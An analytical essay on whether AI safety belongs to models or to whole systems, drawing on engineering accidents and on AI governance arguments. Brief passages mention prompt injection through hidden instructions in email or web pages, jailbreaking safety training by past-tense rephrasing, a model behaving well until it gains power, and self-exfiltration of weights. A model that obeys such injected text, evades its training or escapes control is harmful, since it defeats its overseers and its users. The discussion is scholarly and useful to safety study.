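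The two systems were different components, and the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* on the aircraft describes how they differed. On the tanker, MCAS used at least two sensors, moved the horizontal stabiliser only once per activation, and had limited power to push the nose down. Pilots could switch it off by pulling back on the stick. On the 737 MAX, it used one sensor at a time and could activate repeatedly, and pilots had to work through an emergency procedure to stop it. In March 2016, a year before the aircraft's certification, Boeing also let MCAS act at lower speeds and raised the limit on how far it could move the stabiliser from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. On the first flight that crashed, a faulty sensor made it activate more than 20 times.

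The 737 MAX case shows that a safety record applies to a particular component in a particular system. Boeing had changed both, so the case doesn't show that one program is safe in a tanker and deadly in an airliner. It may even count against the idea that danger lies only in the context, because a version of MCAS that acts once, with little force, on the readings of two sensors would probably be safer than the 737 MAX's version in either aircraft. After the crashes, Boeing began changing the airliner's version to rely on two sensors.

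The context also mattered. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted activation and respond within about four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic". The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing never told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about this. Boeing had also obtained permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The crews of the two flights had to work out what was happening while several alarms were going off. Better-informed crews might have saved the aircraft, which is a reason to fix the training as well as the program, but it does not make the program harmless.

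### Interaction: accidents without a broken part

A third argument starts from accidents in which nothing seems to have gone wrong with any component:

1. A component works correctly if it meets its specified requirements.
2. In some accidents, every component works correctly.
3. An accident therefore does not require any component to fail.
4. Showing that every component meets its requirements therefore does not show that the system is safe.

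Leveson uses Ariane 5 and the Mars Polar Lander as examples. False signals from the lander's unfolding legs may have made its program shut off the engines too soon, in which case the lander would have hit the ground at 22 metres per second, according to Dr. Dobb's. Nobody can be certain, because the lander sent back no data during its descent. SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* calls the evidence for an early shutdown "compelling", but says the investigators could not rule out other causes, such as an unsurvivable landing site or micrometeoroid damage to the heat shield.

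Even if the engines did shut down early, it is debatable whether every component worked correctly, as Leveson says. NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss (1998)* (2001) seems to agree with Leveson, since it states that neither the software requirements nor the test plans called for verifying that the program was immune to such signals. It adds that engineers did not repeat the full test of the legs after correcting some wiring. But Dr. Dobb's reports that the software was required to ignore the false signals, and that the programmers did not account for them properly because the requirement failed to describe them. If so, the program arguably broke a requirement, and the loss was an ordinary component failure.

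The two accounts may differ only over what counts as a requirement, since an instruction that programmers cannot interpret is hardly better than none. Still, the premise that every component worked correctly depends on what investigators count as a complete requirement, and Leveson's testimony about coding errors has the same weakness.

Other cases are less open to dispute. In *System Safety in Computer-Controlled Automotive Systems*, Leveson cites an FAA directive about an aircraft whose stall warning could come late, but only if the stall began while the flaps were moving. Each part did what its specification required. In another of her examples, an F-16's computer raised the landing gear on a test pilot's command while the aircraft was still on the runway. The command was valid, and nobody had required the program to check first whether the wheels were carrying the aircraft's weight.

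Safety engineers summarise such cases by saying that safety is an "emergent" property. Kroll and colleagues call a property emergent if people can describe it briefly for the whole system, but only in a long or awkward way for the parts. In this modest sense, the word does not imply that a system has powers its parts cannot explain. "The engines run until the lander is on the ground" briefly describes what the lander should do. To say the same thing in terms of the parts, an engineer would have to list every signal the leg sensors can produce, including the false ones, when each can occur, which of them the program stores, and at what altitude it reads them.

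Everything on that list is ordinary physics and logic, and somebody who had all of it could work out in advance that the engines would stop too soon. The Ariane investigators did something similar after the event when they ran the reference unit's software on a ground computer with the trajectory from the real flight and reproduced the whole chain of failures. But each item tends to belong to a different team, and the problem becomes visible only when somebody puts the items together.

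The interaction argument supports the reading about evidence, because it shows that checking components one at a time is not enough. It also supports the practical advice to look for hazards at the level of the system. It supports the literal reading only for people who already accept Leveson's definition of a hazard. Even when a hazard is found by looking at the whole system, the repair may belong in a single component. According to Route Fifty's *Line of missing code doomed Mars spacecraft* (2000), one more line of code would have fixed the lander's problem. Engineers had to think about the legs, sensors and engines together to see that the program needed that line.

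Good components can make a bad system, but it does not follow that bad components are harmless or that an engineer's choice of component makes no difference. Kroll and colleagues themselves call checking components "necessary" as well as insufficient, and they hold that this applies to large foundation models too.

### Changing the component instead

The reuse argument works like an experiment in which the program stays the same, the rocket changes and the outcome differs, much as Leveson keeps the gun but moves it from a desert to a mall. The same method can be used to keep the context and change the component. If engineers had kept Ariane 5 and its trajectory but switched off the alignment function at lift-off, as the board later recommended, the fatal conversion would not have happened in flight. If Boeing had kept the 737 MAX and its crews but given MCAS a second sensor to compare with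 the first, one faulty sensor would probably not have been enough to bring down either aircraft. The Mars Polar Lander needed one more line of code. The evidence that context matters is therefore of the same kind as the evidence that the component matters, and it often comes from the same accidents.

Some notation makes the gap in the inference easier to see. Let *p*(*c*, *x*) be the probability of a loss when component *c* works in context *x*. The three arguments show, at most, that for some components *p*(*c*, *x*) changes when *x* changes. Two further statements are easy to confuse with this one:

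- In a given context, *p*(*c*, *x*) is the same for every component.
- For a given component, *p*(*c*, *x*) is low in most contexts.

Neither conclusion follows, because a pair of contrasting cases cannot distinguish a program that leads to a loss in few settings from one that does so in most. Suppose program A leads to a loss in one of ten possible settings and program B in nine. Both programs depend on their context, and for either one, somebody could find a safe setting and a disastrous one and conclude that the program was not dangerous by itself.

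To distinguish A from B, an analyst has to ask how often people would use each program in each setting. If *w*(*x*) is the share of use in setting *x*, the expected rate of loss is the sum of *w*(*x*) × *p*(*c*, *x*) over all settings. With use spread evenly across the ten, the rate is 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B. If 95 per cent of B's use took place in its one safe setting, its rate would fall to 0.05, which is lower than A's. A defender of the slogan can therefore fairly say that the rate depends on where a component is used as well as on the component itself. But a company about to release a component to the public has little control over *w*(*x*), and it would be reckless to treat A and B alike because both are safe somewhere.

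Ariane's reference software resembles program A, since the flaw mattered only on a rocket that gained horizontal speed unusually quickly. Ransomware is closer to program B. Security researchers can run it harmlessly on an isolated machine that holds nothing worth keeping, but few computers that people rely on are like that. Saying that ransomware is not hazardous by itself would therefore be literally correct but terrible advice.

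The engineers who defend the claim allow for such differences in their own methods. McDermid tells analysts to look for conditions in the software that would cause a system hazard, either in combination with other credible conditions or by being "sufficient in themselves". Once the software is installed, conditions of the second kind would cause a hazard without a fault anywhere else. Leveson writes in her paper on cars that software can be correct and "still be unsafe", for example when it does things that go beyond its requirements. Given what she says elsewhere, this wording is probably loose, but it is hard to avoid because engineers need some way to say that one program is more dangerous to install than another.

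None of this assigns the component a percentage of the blame. When a loss requires both a flawed program and a fast rocket, the blame cannot be split between them, just as a rectangle's area cannot be split between its width and its height. Leveson makes a related point about an American Airlines flight that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The pilot meant to select a radio beacon called Rozo but typed "R", the code for a different beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains. Leveson lists seven explanations, including the pilot's error, the design of the flight computer and the lack of a worldwide standard for navigation data. She argues that each fully explains what happened, and that the choice between them may reveal more about the person choosing than about the accident. That caution should also apply to anyone who blames "the system" in order to clear a component.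 Even if analysts cannot divide up the blame for one accident, they can still ask which of two flight computers would have led to fewer accidents.

Kroll and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion about AI. They reject questions about risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself, especially when such questions distract from how components interact in real systems. The accidents they describe are good reasons to study real systems, but they do not rule out an AI model that could bring danger into most of the systems it joins. Whether a model could do so depends on the values of *p*(*c*, *x*) for particular models across many settings, and accidents involving reactors, rockets and airliners provide almost no information about those values.

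## How the claim has been applied to general-purpose models

Several researchers have argued that the system-safety claim also holds for general-purpose AI models. They agree that nobody can judge whether a model is safe without knowing how people will use it. But some conclude that governments should regulate the uses of models rather than the models themselves, while others conclude that nobody should rely on such models for anything dangerous.

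The usual starting point is *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024). They write that, with a few exceptions, safety questions have no meaningful answer without a specified context. They focus mainly on misuse, whereas safety engineers had mostly been thinking about accidents.

### The phishing argument

Suppose a criminal wants an office worker to open an infected file. He asks a model for a short email saying that a project deadline has moved and that the details are in the attachment. A real manager might send the same email. Only the attachment is malicious, and the criminal does not show it to the model. The model therefore has the same information in both cases and cannot help the manager while refusing the criminal. To be certain that the model never wrote a phishing email, a developer would have to stop it from writing emails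 at all.

Narayanan and Kapoor see the same pattern in disinformation and homework. A model that never stated a falsehood could still summarise true news stories for a propagandist, who would add the misleading context afterwards. They cite research finding that true but misleading information on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did. Similarly, a model asked to write an essay about the French Revolution cannot determine whether the essay is somebody's homework.

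Narayanan and Kapoor's argument differs from Leveson's. They argue that the model has too little information to judge a request, whereas she argues that losses come from interactions between components, regardless of how much information any one component has. Her argument would still apply to a model with access to the attachment and the criminal's other messages, but theirs would not.

The argument that a model lacks the context to recognize an attack is weaker when the model can see more of the work. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes an attacker who collects personal details from social media, picks targets, writes to them and then uses the stolen passwords. It argues that none of these tasks is necessarily malicious, and that what makes the whole harmful exists only in the attacker's own code. This assumes that the attacker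 sends the model one small request at a time. But models now often work as agents, which carry out long tasks with tools, and an agent that did all four steps would have most of the missing context. The argument still applies if the attacker divides the work between separate sessions, but hiding the purpose takes more effort than it used to.

A developer could also give the model more information about its users. *AI as Normal Technology* rejects this because it violates "least privilege", the security rule that a program should have access only to what it needs, and because it gives thieves more personal data to steal. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) instead proposes that the service check users' identities, employers or professional certificates, sort the model's outputs into categories, and release some categories only to people with the right credentials. This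 might work for virology, where a person's employer is some evidence of their purpose. It would do less to prevent phishing, since a verified marketing manager can still attach an infected file to an email.

### Exceptions and the cost of refusing

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some content is a problem however it is used, such as sexual images of children or copyrighted text that a model has memorised. They think it is important to train models to refuse to produce such images.

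They originally also listed intimate images made without the subject's consent. They withdrew that example when a reader pointed out that a model does not know whether the subject has consented, and could avoid such images only by refusing to make any intimate images. They added that many developers do this, and that refusing is worthwhile here but would not be for emails.

The correction appears in a footnote, but it changes the argument considerably. It means that a model's ignorance of context does not rule out a safeguard inside the model. What matters is the cost of refusing everybody. Let *q* be the share of requests of some kind that are malicious, *H* the harm that answering a malicious request would add, and *B* the benefit of answering a legitimate one. Refusing all such requests is worthwhile if

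*qH* > (1 − *q*)*B*.

For emails, the share of malicious requests (*q*) is tiny, the harm from each (*H*) is moderate, and refusing would deny nearly everybody the benefit (*B*), so refusing makes no sense. For intimate images, *B* is small enough that refusing is reasonable. If only one in a million questions about some laboratory technique came from a would-be bioterrorist, refusing to answer could still be right, provided that *H* was more than about a million times *B*.

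Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that *H* is smaller than it looks, because it includes only what the model adds. They argue that information about creating pathogens is already on the internet, and that the hard parts are getting the materials, growing the organism without killing it or infecting oneself, and spreading it. That may have been right about the models of early 2024. But because it is a claim about what particular models can do, it needs to be tested again for each new model and cannot follow from a general principle about context.

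Their argument is also narrower than the essay's title suggests, since they say it applies less strongly to bias, accidents and several other kinds of failure. They write that "studying models makes sense" when people rely too heavily on a model's legal or medical advice, and they point to an investigation in which most models frequently gave wrong answers to questions about an election. So by their own account, people can learn something useful about ordinary mistakes by testing a model by itself.

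### Defences outside the model

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend putting most defences against misuse where attackers use a model's output. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, for example, can stop a phishing message whether a person or a model wrote it. Narayanan and Kapoor also want red teams, whose testers play the part of attackers, to find out what attackers can newly do and warn defenders, because testing whether somebody can misuse a model will always show that they can. They want outsiders to lead this work, because a developer that built the best possible hacking tool from its own model might find the model dangerous and have no way to fix it.

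The system-safety view still leaves plenty of work for a company that runs a model on its own servers, because the company can provide defences outside the model. For example, it can monitor accounts for misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is much easier to judge an account from hundreds of queries than to judge one query as it arrives.

By 2025 their position was firmer. *AI as Normal Technology* describes the weakness of refusal training as inherent and unlikely to be fixable, though it grants that such training reduces harmful or biased outputs and slows casual attackers. It also extends the conclusion to misalignment, in which a model acts against the intentions of its developer or user. The phishing argument does not support this extension, because it relies on the user hiding information from the model, and a misaligned model might have full information about what it was doing.

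For misalignment, Narayanan and Kapoor rely mainly on the claim that organisations won't let a system make consequential decisions until it has behaved well in less important ones. Many organisations probably do work like that, but a model that behaved well only until it had gained enough power would pass those early trials. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this possibility and call it an engineering problem for developers to address during development and deployment, partly by examining the system's internals, so part of the defence again depends on the model itself.

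In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that open models, which anyone can download and run, added little cybersecurity risk from automated searches for vulnerabilities. That judgement is now out of date. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier and Lie, 2026) warns about Anthropic's Mythos, a model that can find thousands of exploitable flaws in systems everybody depends on. Mythos is not an open model, but open models are close behind closed ones. *Import AI 452* (Clark, 2026) reports a study in which the open model GLM-5 was 5.7 months behind the best closed models at offensive hacking.

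Narayanan and Kapoor still list the essay in *At a glance*, a 2026 index of their work, and its argument about context does not depend on its judgement about cybersecurity. The same search for flaws can help a defender repair them or an attacker exploit them. But their method compares each new model with what already exists, so a verdict of "low" may not hold for later models.

### From context to regulation

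In *Blenders Versus Bombs* (2024), which opposes a Californian bill on AI models, the computer scientist and entrepreneur Andrew Ng cites Narayanan and Kapoor's essay and draws a broader conclusion from it. Ng compares a model to an electric motor and argues that nobody can tell whether a blender is safe by examining its motor. He adds that a law making motor manufacturers liable for every harmful use might prevent some guided bombs, but would also deprive society of blenders, electric vehicles and dialysis machines. He concludes that safety is a property of applications and that lawmakers should deal with those.

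The comparison is a fair objection to unlimited liability, but it does not show that motor manufacturers should have no duties. A badly insulated motor can give someone an electric shock in a blender or a dialysis machine, and an inspector could find the fault before it was installed in either. Narayanan and Kapoor do not go as far as Ng. They think developers have a moral obligation to bear some of the costs of misuse, and they suggest requiring anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse.

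Cullen O'Keefe wrote the most direct reply to their essay, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024). He agrees with many of their points but argues that some safety measures work best in the model and others in the surrounding system or the deployment, and that it is unhelpful to rule out either kind entirely.

O'Keefe is answering a slightly different question, since the best place to intervene need not be where safety resides. Leveson could accept his conclusion without giving up hers, because an analyst who starts from the system may well trace a hazard to the model, as with the missing line of code in the Mars Polar Lander. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that training models to refuse has some use. The remaining dispute is about how often the model is the best place to act, and no principle about context can settle that.

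The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sorts safeguards in a way that fits O'Keefe's view. Model-level safeguards change the model's parameters, system-level safeguards monitor or filter its inputs and outputs, and societal-level safeguards operate in the wider world. Each has its advantages. A refusal trained into a model carries over to every product that uses it, even if the product's designers never considered the danger, whereas designers have to add a filter to each product. But a filter is easier to adapt to a particular hospital or factory. A societal-level safeguard such as an email scanner still works after an attacker has downloaded a model and trained the refusals out of it.

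### Reliability and the curse of flexibility

Roel Dobbe, who is closer to Leveson's tradition, responds in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) to the International AI Safety Report, a review of general-purpose AI by 96 experts. The report's glossary defines safety as avoiding harmful outputs, and a system as one or more models together with parts such as interfaces and filters. Dobbe objects that this definition of a system leaves out the people. An analyst who adopted it might never consider training the users, changing their procedures or banning a use, because none of these would count as a change to the system.

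Dobbe also objects that technical methods improve a model's reliability but cannot by themselves support a claim that it is safe. One such method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the kinds they prefer more likely. He illustrates Leveson's distinction between reliability and safety with two opposite examples. More accurate facial recognition helps a government that wants to persecute people do so more efficiently. Weather forecasts for aviation are often wrong, but flying remains safe because pilots receive fresh measurements and train for sudden changes.

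"Reliability" is an awkward word for what this training does to a general-purpose model, though, because reliability means meeting requirements and such a model has few. A developer that trains a model not to explain how to make a poison reduces a danger that the model would otherwise bring into almost any product, but does not make the model better at a specified job. This does not make any of those products safe, as Dobbe says, but it does more for safety than the word "reliability" suggests.

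His deeper worry is what Leveson calls the "curse of flexibility". The strength of steel limits how much weight an engineer can add to a bridge, but software has no such physical limit, so people keep adding functions. When something goes wrong, they tend to add more code instead of reconsidering the design. The limit becomes how much the engineers can understand. According to Leveson, the worst trouble comes when nobody knows what a program is supposed to do, or even what it must avoid doing.

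Dobbe argued in 2022 that large language models are "unsafe by design" because they are complex and flexible, and because developers struggle to impose reasonable safety requirements on them. In 2025 he called generative AI the epitome of the curse of flexibility. He adds that building a product on another company's model is outsourcing, which Leveson has long regarded as a source of trouble because it separates the people who make the software from those who know the setting where it is used, such as a hospital ward or factory floor.

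Dobbe concludes that "Safe General-Purpose AI" is an oxymoron. He says such systems are "in some ways" fundamentally unsafe. For many safety-critical settings, he suggests simpler models that engineers can analyse.

### Not safe, but not hazardous?

This answer is hard to reconcile with Leveson's view, which Dobbe endorses, that claims about the safety of software are meaningless without its context. On that view, calling a model unsafe without specifying its context should be as meaningless as calling it safe.

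Dobbe calls general-purpose *systems* unsafe because they are complex, inscrutable and meant for too many purposes. The systems get most of these features from the model, and changing the users or the procedures would not remove them. This weakens a possible reply from Dobbe, that he was describing systems and a system includes its context.

A better reply is that something can fail to qualify as safe without being hazardous. Nobody can justifiably call an unlabelled bottle in a laboratory safe, and sensible staff will handle it as though it were dangerous. But it may contain water, in which case a report that called it poison would be false. Calling something safe means promising that it will not lead to a loss under some range of conditions, which requires a description of those conditions and evidence about them, whereas calling it hazardous means saying that it has some particular dangerous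 feature.

David Manheim had made a similar point in *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*. Engineers rate a metal rod to carry a certain load for a certain time within a certain temperature range, so a test can show that the rod falls short. Language models have no such specification, so they have no defined way to fail, and Manheim argues that nobody can meaningfully say they have passed. He calls a model released without a clear statement of its safe uses, and without evidence for that statement, "an unsafe model".

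One commenter replied that a rod which meets a standard would hold a car together just as well if nobody had written the standard, though using it would be unwise. Manheim accepted that he was really criticizing people's claims and their confidence in them. In a discussion headed *AI safety "thought" is more-or-less evenly distributed*, he added that he thinks red teaming and similar evaluations are a great idea, and that their existence implies a model could do badly.

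Manheim wants the kind of statement that engineers of self-driving cars call an operational design domain. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* explains that this domain sets out the conditions in which a system is meant to work, which for a car include road layout, speed limits and weather. The safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf has argued that general-purpose models lack such a domain, which leaves an assessor with no bounded set of conditions to examine. A company's list of forbidden uses does not provide one, because it does not identify where anyone has shown that the model works.

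A hospital that uses a model only to sort appointment requests can close this gap by writing down a domain for that product and testing the model within it. A safe product can therefore contain a general-purpose model, even though "safe general-purpose AI" may be an oxymoron when it describes a model offered for every purpose. Dobbe's practical advice is more modest than his slogan and concerns safety-critical settings.

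This reading makes Dobbe and Manheim consistent, and it also makes the claim that software is never hazardous by itself somewhat less reassuring. If a model is neither safe nor dangerous apart from its context, a company that advertises a safe model is making the same mistake as a critic who calls it dangerous.

But the reading does not cover everything Dobbe says. "Unsafe by design" means more than "nobody has shown that it is safe". He also writes that pushing systems to be more general takes them into more complex domains with "inherent sources of hazard". On this stronger view, a flexible and inscrutable model makes hazards harder to find and prevent in most of the systems that use it. In the notation of the previous section, *p*(*c*, *x*) would be higher in many settings *x* for such a model than for a simpler program doing the same job. That is a claim about the component. Dobbe can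 consistently believe both that safety belongs to systems and that some components make safe systems harder to build, as brittle steel does in construction. But he then has to accept that examining a component can reveal something about danger.

Another commenter on Manheim's post ended up in the same position. The commenter wrote that, except for some exotic concerns, there are no unsafe models, only unsafe applications. In the same comment, they praised tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 by ARC, an outside group, for showing that the model was unlikely to fail in certain dangerous ways inside any system that was not already dangerously capable. If that is right, a test of one component supported a conclusion about an enormous range of systems.

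### Many components in one

General-purpose models also make it harder to say what counts as a "component". Kroll and colleagues warn that a large foundation model combines a vast number of components, inputs and human decisions, so treating it as a single component may only seem to leave fewer interactions to worry about. A clinic might once have used separate programs to translate a patient's message, summarise it and look up a medicine, with a member of staff reading the result at each stage. One model can now do all three, which removes the points between stages where somebody could have noticed a mistranslation.

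Kroll and colleagues take this as a reason not to be reassured when the model tests well, because the tests cover only one component. The observation also supports a conclusion they do not draw, which is that if accidents come from interactions, and many of the interactions now take place inside the model, some of the danger is probably inside it too. Leveson's theory lets the analyst choose the system boundary, so an analyst could draw it around the model and treat the model as a system. This is hard in practice because a neural network has billions of numbers and no list of what each part is supposed to do, whereas each part of the old clinic's software had a name and a job.

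*The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) traces a model's conduct to the human decisions that went into it. The four main sources are the data, the rankings people gave to the model's outputs, the written principles its developer trained it on, and the thresholds at which the developer adds safeguards. On this view, the model's judgement comes from people, and when commentators say a model has "gone rogue", it has broken a rule written by people who did not anticipate the circumstances. The "conscience fallacy" is the belief that a system is safe because somebody has installed a conscience in its most visible component.

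Singhal applies this to AI companies' safety frameworks for handling dangerous capabilities, and argues that they make a model secure without showing that a system is safe. Singhal writes that a gun locked in a cabinet is secure, but that laws, training and social norms keep people from being shot. Safety concerns the whole system, including the people in it, and depends on how much risk a society will tolerate. Security depends on a policy that the owner writes, and its measures guard a boundary that is often drawn around one component. Safety work can pause once the remaining risk is tolerable, but security work must continue because attackers adapt.

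Companies could object that their frameworks already consider deployment and the harm that remains after safeguards. Singhal grants that starting from a model's capabilities is reasonable and that safeguards in the model are necessary, but leaves open how well they work. Singhal objects that the developer chooses which risks to consider, sets the thresholds and then judges its own work. This is a serious objection about who decides, but it has little bearing on where the danger lies. An independent regulator could adopt the same thresholds for the same model, which would make the regime accountable to society but leave it focused on a component.

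Singhal's proposed remedies extend far into model development. They include rules about training data, principles that bind the company as well as the model, and gradual expansion from small domains to larger ones. A developer that kept its methods secret would have to show that its model was not responsible for any reported harm. Ng used the idea that safety does not reside in the model to argue against regulating models, while Singhal uses much the same idea to argue for supervising their development closely, so the premise evidently does not favor either conclusion.

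Singhal also points out a danger of using one model in many places. In most institutions, an important decision passes through several people, who may catch each other's mistakes. A model merges much of that judgement into a single set of weights, so a skewed guideline for ranking its outputs can affect every deployment at once unless a later check catches the error. The Space Shuttle's four identical primary computers had the same weakness, but the Shuttle also carried a separately written backup. By contrast, two companies that build on the same model may not know that they share its flaws.

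## The objection from broad latent capabilities

Companies that build on the same model share its skills as well as its flaws, including skills that none of them asked for. A florist's chatbot and a bank's document reader may both run on a model that can write software for breaking into computers. This suggests an objection to the system-safety claim. If a model brings dangerous skills with it wherever people install it, there may be little point in saying that the hazard belongs to the context. In steps:

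1. A general-purpose model has capabilities that the company deploying it did not choose and does not need.
2. Some of those capabilities could contribute to a serious loss.
3. Ordinary access to the model, such as a box to type in, is enough to draw them out.
4. Nearly every context that contains the model gives somebody ordinary access to it.
5. Nearly every context that contains the model therefore contains a hazard.
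6. Naming the context therefore adds little to a description of the hazard.

Researchers have published the parts of this argument more often than the whole. Much of the support for the early premises comes from Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*. They explain that a model learns its skills from data instead of following handwritten instructions, and that developers cannot always predict which behaviours will emerge from training. A florist who rents the model knows even less. They also report that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. With ordinary access, researchers have got past models' safety training just by putting harmful requests in the past tense.

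None of this commits Bengio and colleagues to the conclusion, and they treat the place of deployment as a separate condition when they discuss loss of control. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) come a little closer in *The Singapore Consensus*, a research agenda that grew out of a conference of AI scientists. They write that if a system could substantially help malicious users carry out cyberattacks, this "may be considered an unacceptable risk". They specify the kind of user but not the setting. Testing models for dangerous capabilities before release rests on a similar thought, since testers cannot know most of the settings in which people will use the model.

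Step 5 follows fairly naturally from the premises, at least under Leveson's definition, because its worst-case clause requires analysts to assume a malicious or careless user. Step 6 follows less easily, because identifying specific hazards can still be useful when hazards are everywhere. For example, even if every room in a house contains something that could kill a toddler, a parent needs to know what it is in each room.

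### What makes a capability latent

In *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a technical paper on transferring skills between models, a capability is latent if people can draw it out by prompting or steering the model, and absent if the model would need further training. Steering usually means adjusting a model's internal signals while it runs. A chatbot's customers cannot do this, so some latent capabilities are out of their reach.

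A capability may also be present only in part. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes capabilities that are absent, partially present and robustly present. One way to state this precisely is *f*|*A* ≈ *g*, meaning that model *f* has capability *g* over the set of inputs *A*. For example, a model might correctly explain how to make a common poison but get every rare one wrong. For the objection to hold, *A* only has to include something dangerous.

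Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, offer a stricter definition. Roughly, a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it tried. By "trying" they mean only that aiming at the task best explains the model's output. To check whether a model that answers 57 to 23 + 34 is trying to add, a tester can change 23 to 24 and see whether the answer changes, then rephrase the question and see whether the answer stays the same. A model told to answer 57 to everything would fail the first check.

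Reliability matters because a program can produce a correct answer by chance. UNIFORM, an imaginary program that picks each piece of text at random, could print any message, including a recipe for a poison, but that would not make it capable at chemistry. Harding and Sharadin's definition is too strict for hazards in one respect. They do not count a memorised answer as evidence of an ability, but a memorised recipe is as useful to a poisoner as one the model worked out. They also accept that a single occurrence of some harmful outputs may be a concern, so the required reliability has to vary with the harm.

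Under Harding and Sharadin's definition, a test can show that a model has a capability without establishing the premise about ordinary access. They identify a language model with its core mathematical function and treat prompts, content filters and the method of choosing each word as background conditions. A model has a capability if it reliably succeeds under *some* set of these conditions. A refusal therefore does not show that the capability is missing, just as an expert who cannot spot a forged vase in bad light still has the ability to spot forgeries. But the objection requires the right conditions to be available in *nearly every* deployment. A tester who extracts dangerous instructions after a week of work with the filters off has shown that the capability exists, but not that a florist's customers can use it.

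Users of a web product usually control only the prompt. In some customer-service products they can only choose from a fixed menu of questions, so a model may have a general ability that it lacks in that deployment. But Harding and Sharadin point out that a model that could not create malware alone might still help inexperienced programmers create it. Tests of a model by itself can therefore overstate or understate the danger.

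### Skills, tendencies and access

According to Bengio and colleagues, an AI system could escape human control only if it had capabilities that could undermine that control, a propensity (tendency) to use them in that way, and a deployment that gave it the opportunity. They divide the deployment environment into the criticality of what the system deals with, its access to resources and channels, and its permissions. A system with access to cloud computers might create new computing resources or send out copies of its own weights, which a customer-service chatbot could not do. Such tools, channels and permissions are called affordances.

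The same scheme fits misuse if the user's intention takes the place of the model's propensity. The table applies it to four hazards.

| Hazard | Skill involved | What turns it towards harm | Affordance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger receives workable poison instructions | Chemistry | The user's intention | A text box |
| Somebody breaks into a company's network | Finding flaws in software | The user's intention or the model's propensity | Usually a way to run commands on a network |
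| A model copies itself to outside servers | Administering computers | The model's propensity, or an instruction | Access to its weights and to other machines |
| A patient receives the wrong dose | Too little skill in medicine | Nothing | A reader who acts on the answer |

Almost any open-ended chat product has the text box a model needs to give the poison instructions, but many lack the equipment it would need to copy itself to outside servers. The premise about ordinary access is therefore plausible for dangerous information but much less plausible for dangerous actions.

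The wrong dose does not fit the objection, because it results from the model's lack of a skill. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, reject the simple formula that more capable AI means greater danger, because a system's effects also depend on what it may do, who uses it and what safeguards surround it. Training that improves a model's knowledge of toxicology could make its advice on doses safer and its advice on poisons more dangerous. Experiments are needed to determine how far a model's propensities carry over from one context to another.

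### Counting the contexts

A simple measure makes it easier to test whether naming the context really adds little. As before, let *w*(*x*) be the share of use in context *x*. Let *h*(*m*, *x*) be 1 if putting model *m* into context *x* creates a hazard that was not there already, and 0 otherwise. Then

*H*(*m*) = Σ *w*(*x*) *h*(*m*, *x*), summed over all contexts,

is the share of use in which the model creates some hazard. (This *H* is unrelated to the *H* that stood for harm in the rule about refusing requests.) The objection amounts to saying that *H*(*m*) is close to 1 for a general-purpose model.

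The numbers below are made up for illustration. They compare a general-purpose model with a narrow classifier that takes a photograph of a mole and outputs either "refer" or "do not refer". In this example, the office and coding products block questions about toxins.

| Context | Share of use | Hazard from the classifier | Hazard from the general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public chat service | 0.40 | None | Gives a stranger poison instructions |
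| Office assistant that reads email | 0.25 | None | Obeys instructions hidden in a message |
| Coding agent that reads web pages | 0.20 | None | Obeys instructions hidden in a page |
| Skin clinic | 0.05 | Misses a cancer | Misses a cancer |
| Photo sorter with four fixed labels | 0.10 | None | None |

*H* is 0.40 + 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.90 for the general-purpose model and 0.05 for the classifier. This difference, which appears to support the objection, depends on using the same list of contexts for both, and nobody would install a mole classifier in a chat service. If 80 per cent of the classifier's real use took place in clinics and 20 per cent in classrooms, where the teacher already knows the answers, its *H* would be 0.80. A high *H* therefore does not distinguish a general-purpose model from a narrow program that people use for a dangerous job. The classifier differs in that its hazard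 is easy to locate, because anyone who buys it knows that it might miss a cancer.

The hazard also differs from row to row, which the figure of 0.90 does not show. Let *H*ₖ(*m*) be the share of use in which the model creates a particular hazard *k*. It is 0.40 for poison instructions, 0.45 for hidden instructions and 0.05 for missed cancers, so no single hazard is present in even half of use. An engineer who knows only that a product contains the model does not know whether to block questions about toxins or to stop the product from sending email without approval. The context supplies that information, so naming it is still useful in this example, even though the model creates some hazard in nearly all use.

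Naming the context would add much less for a hazard with an *H*ₖ close to 1. Without the filters on the office and coding products, *H*ₖ for poison instructions would rise to 0.85, and an engineer could reasonably call that a hazard of the model itself. The objection is more convincing for a single named hazard than for danger in general.

*H* also says nothing about how likely or how bad a loss would be. The earlier formula for the expected rate of loss becomes a formula for risk if it counts each hazard *k* separately, with probability of loss *p*ₖ(*m*, *x*) per use, and multiplies by the severity *s*ₖ:

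*R*(*m*) = Σ *w*(*x*) *p*ₖ(*m*, *x*) *s*ₖ, summed over all contexts and hazards.

Suppose, again for illustration, that severity means the number of deaths. In the 90 per cent of sessions where the general-purpose model creates a hazard, let the chance of one death be one in 100 million. Its risk is then 9 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per session. If the classifier misses a fatal cancer once in every 10,000 uses in a clinic, its risk is 8 × 10⁻⁵ deaths per use, nearly 9,000 times higher, even though its *H* is lower. But if people hold a billion sessions a day with the general-purpose model and use the classifier 10,000 times a day, the general-purpose model would lead to more deaths in total, nine a day compared with 0.8.

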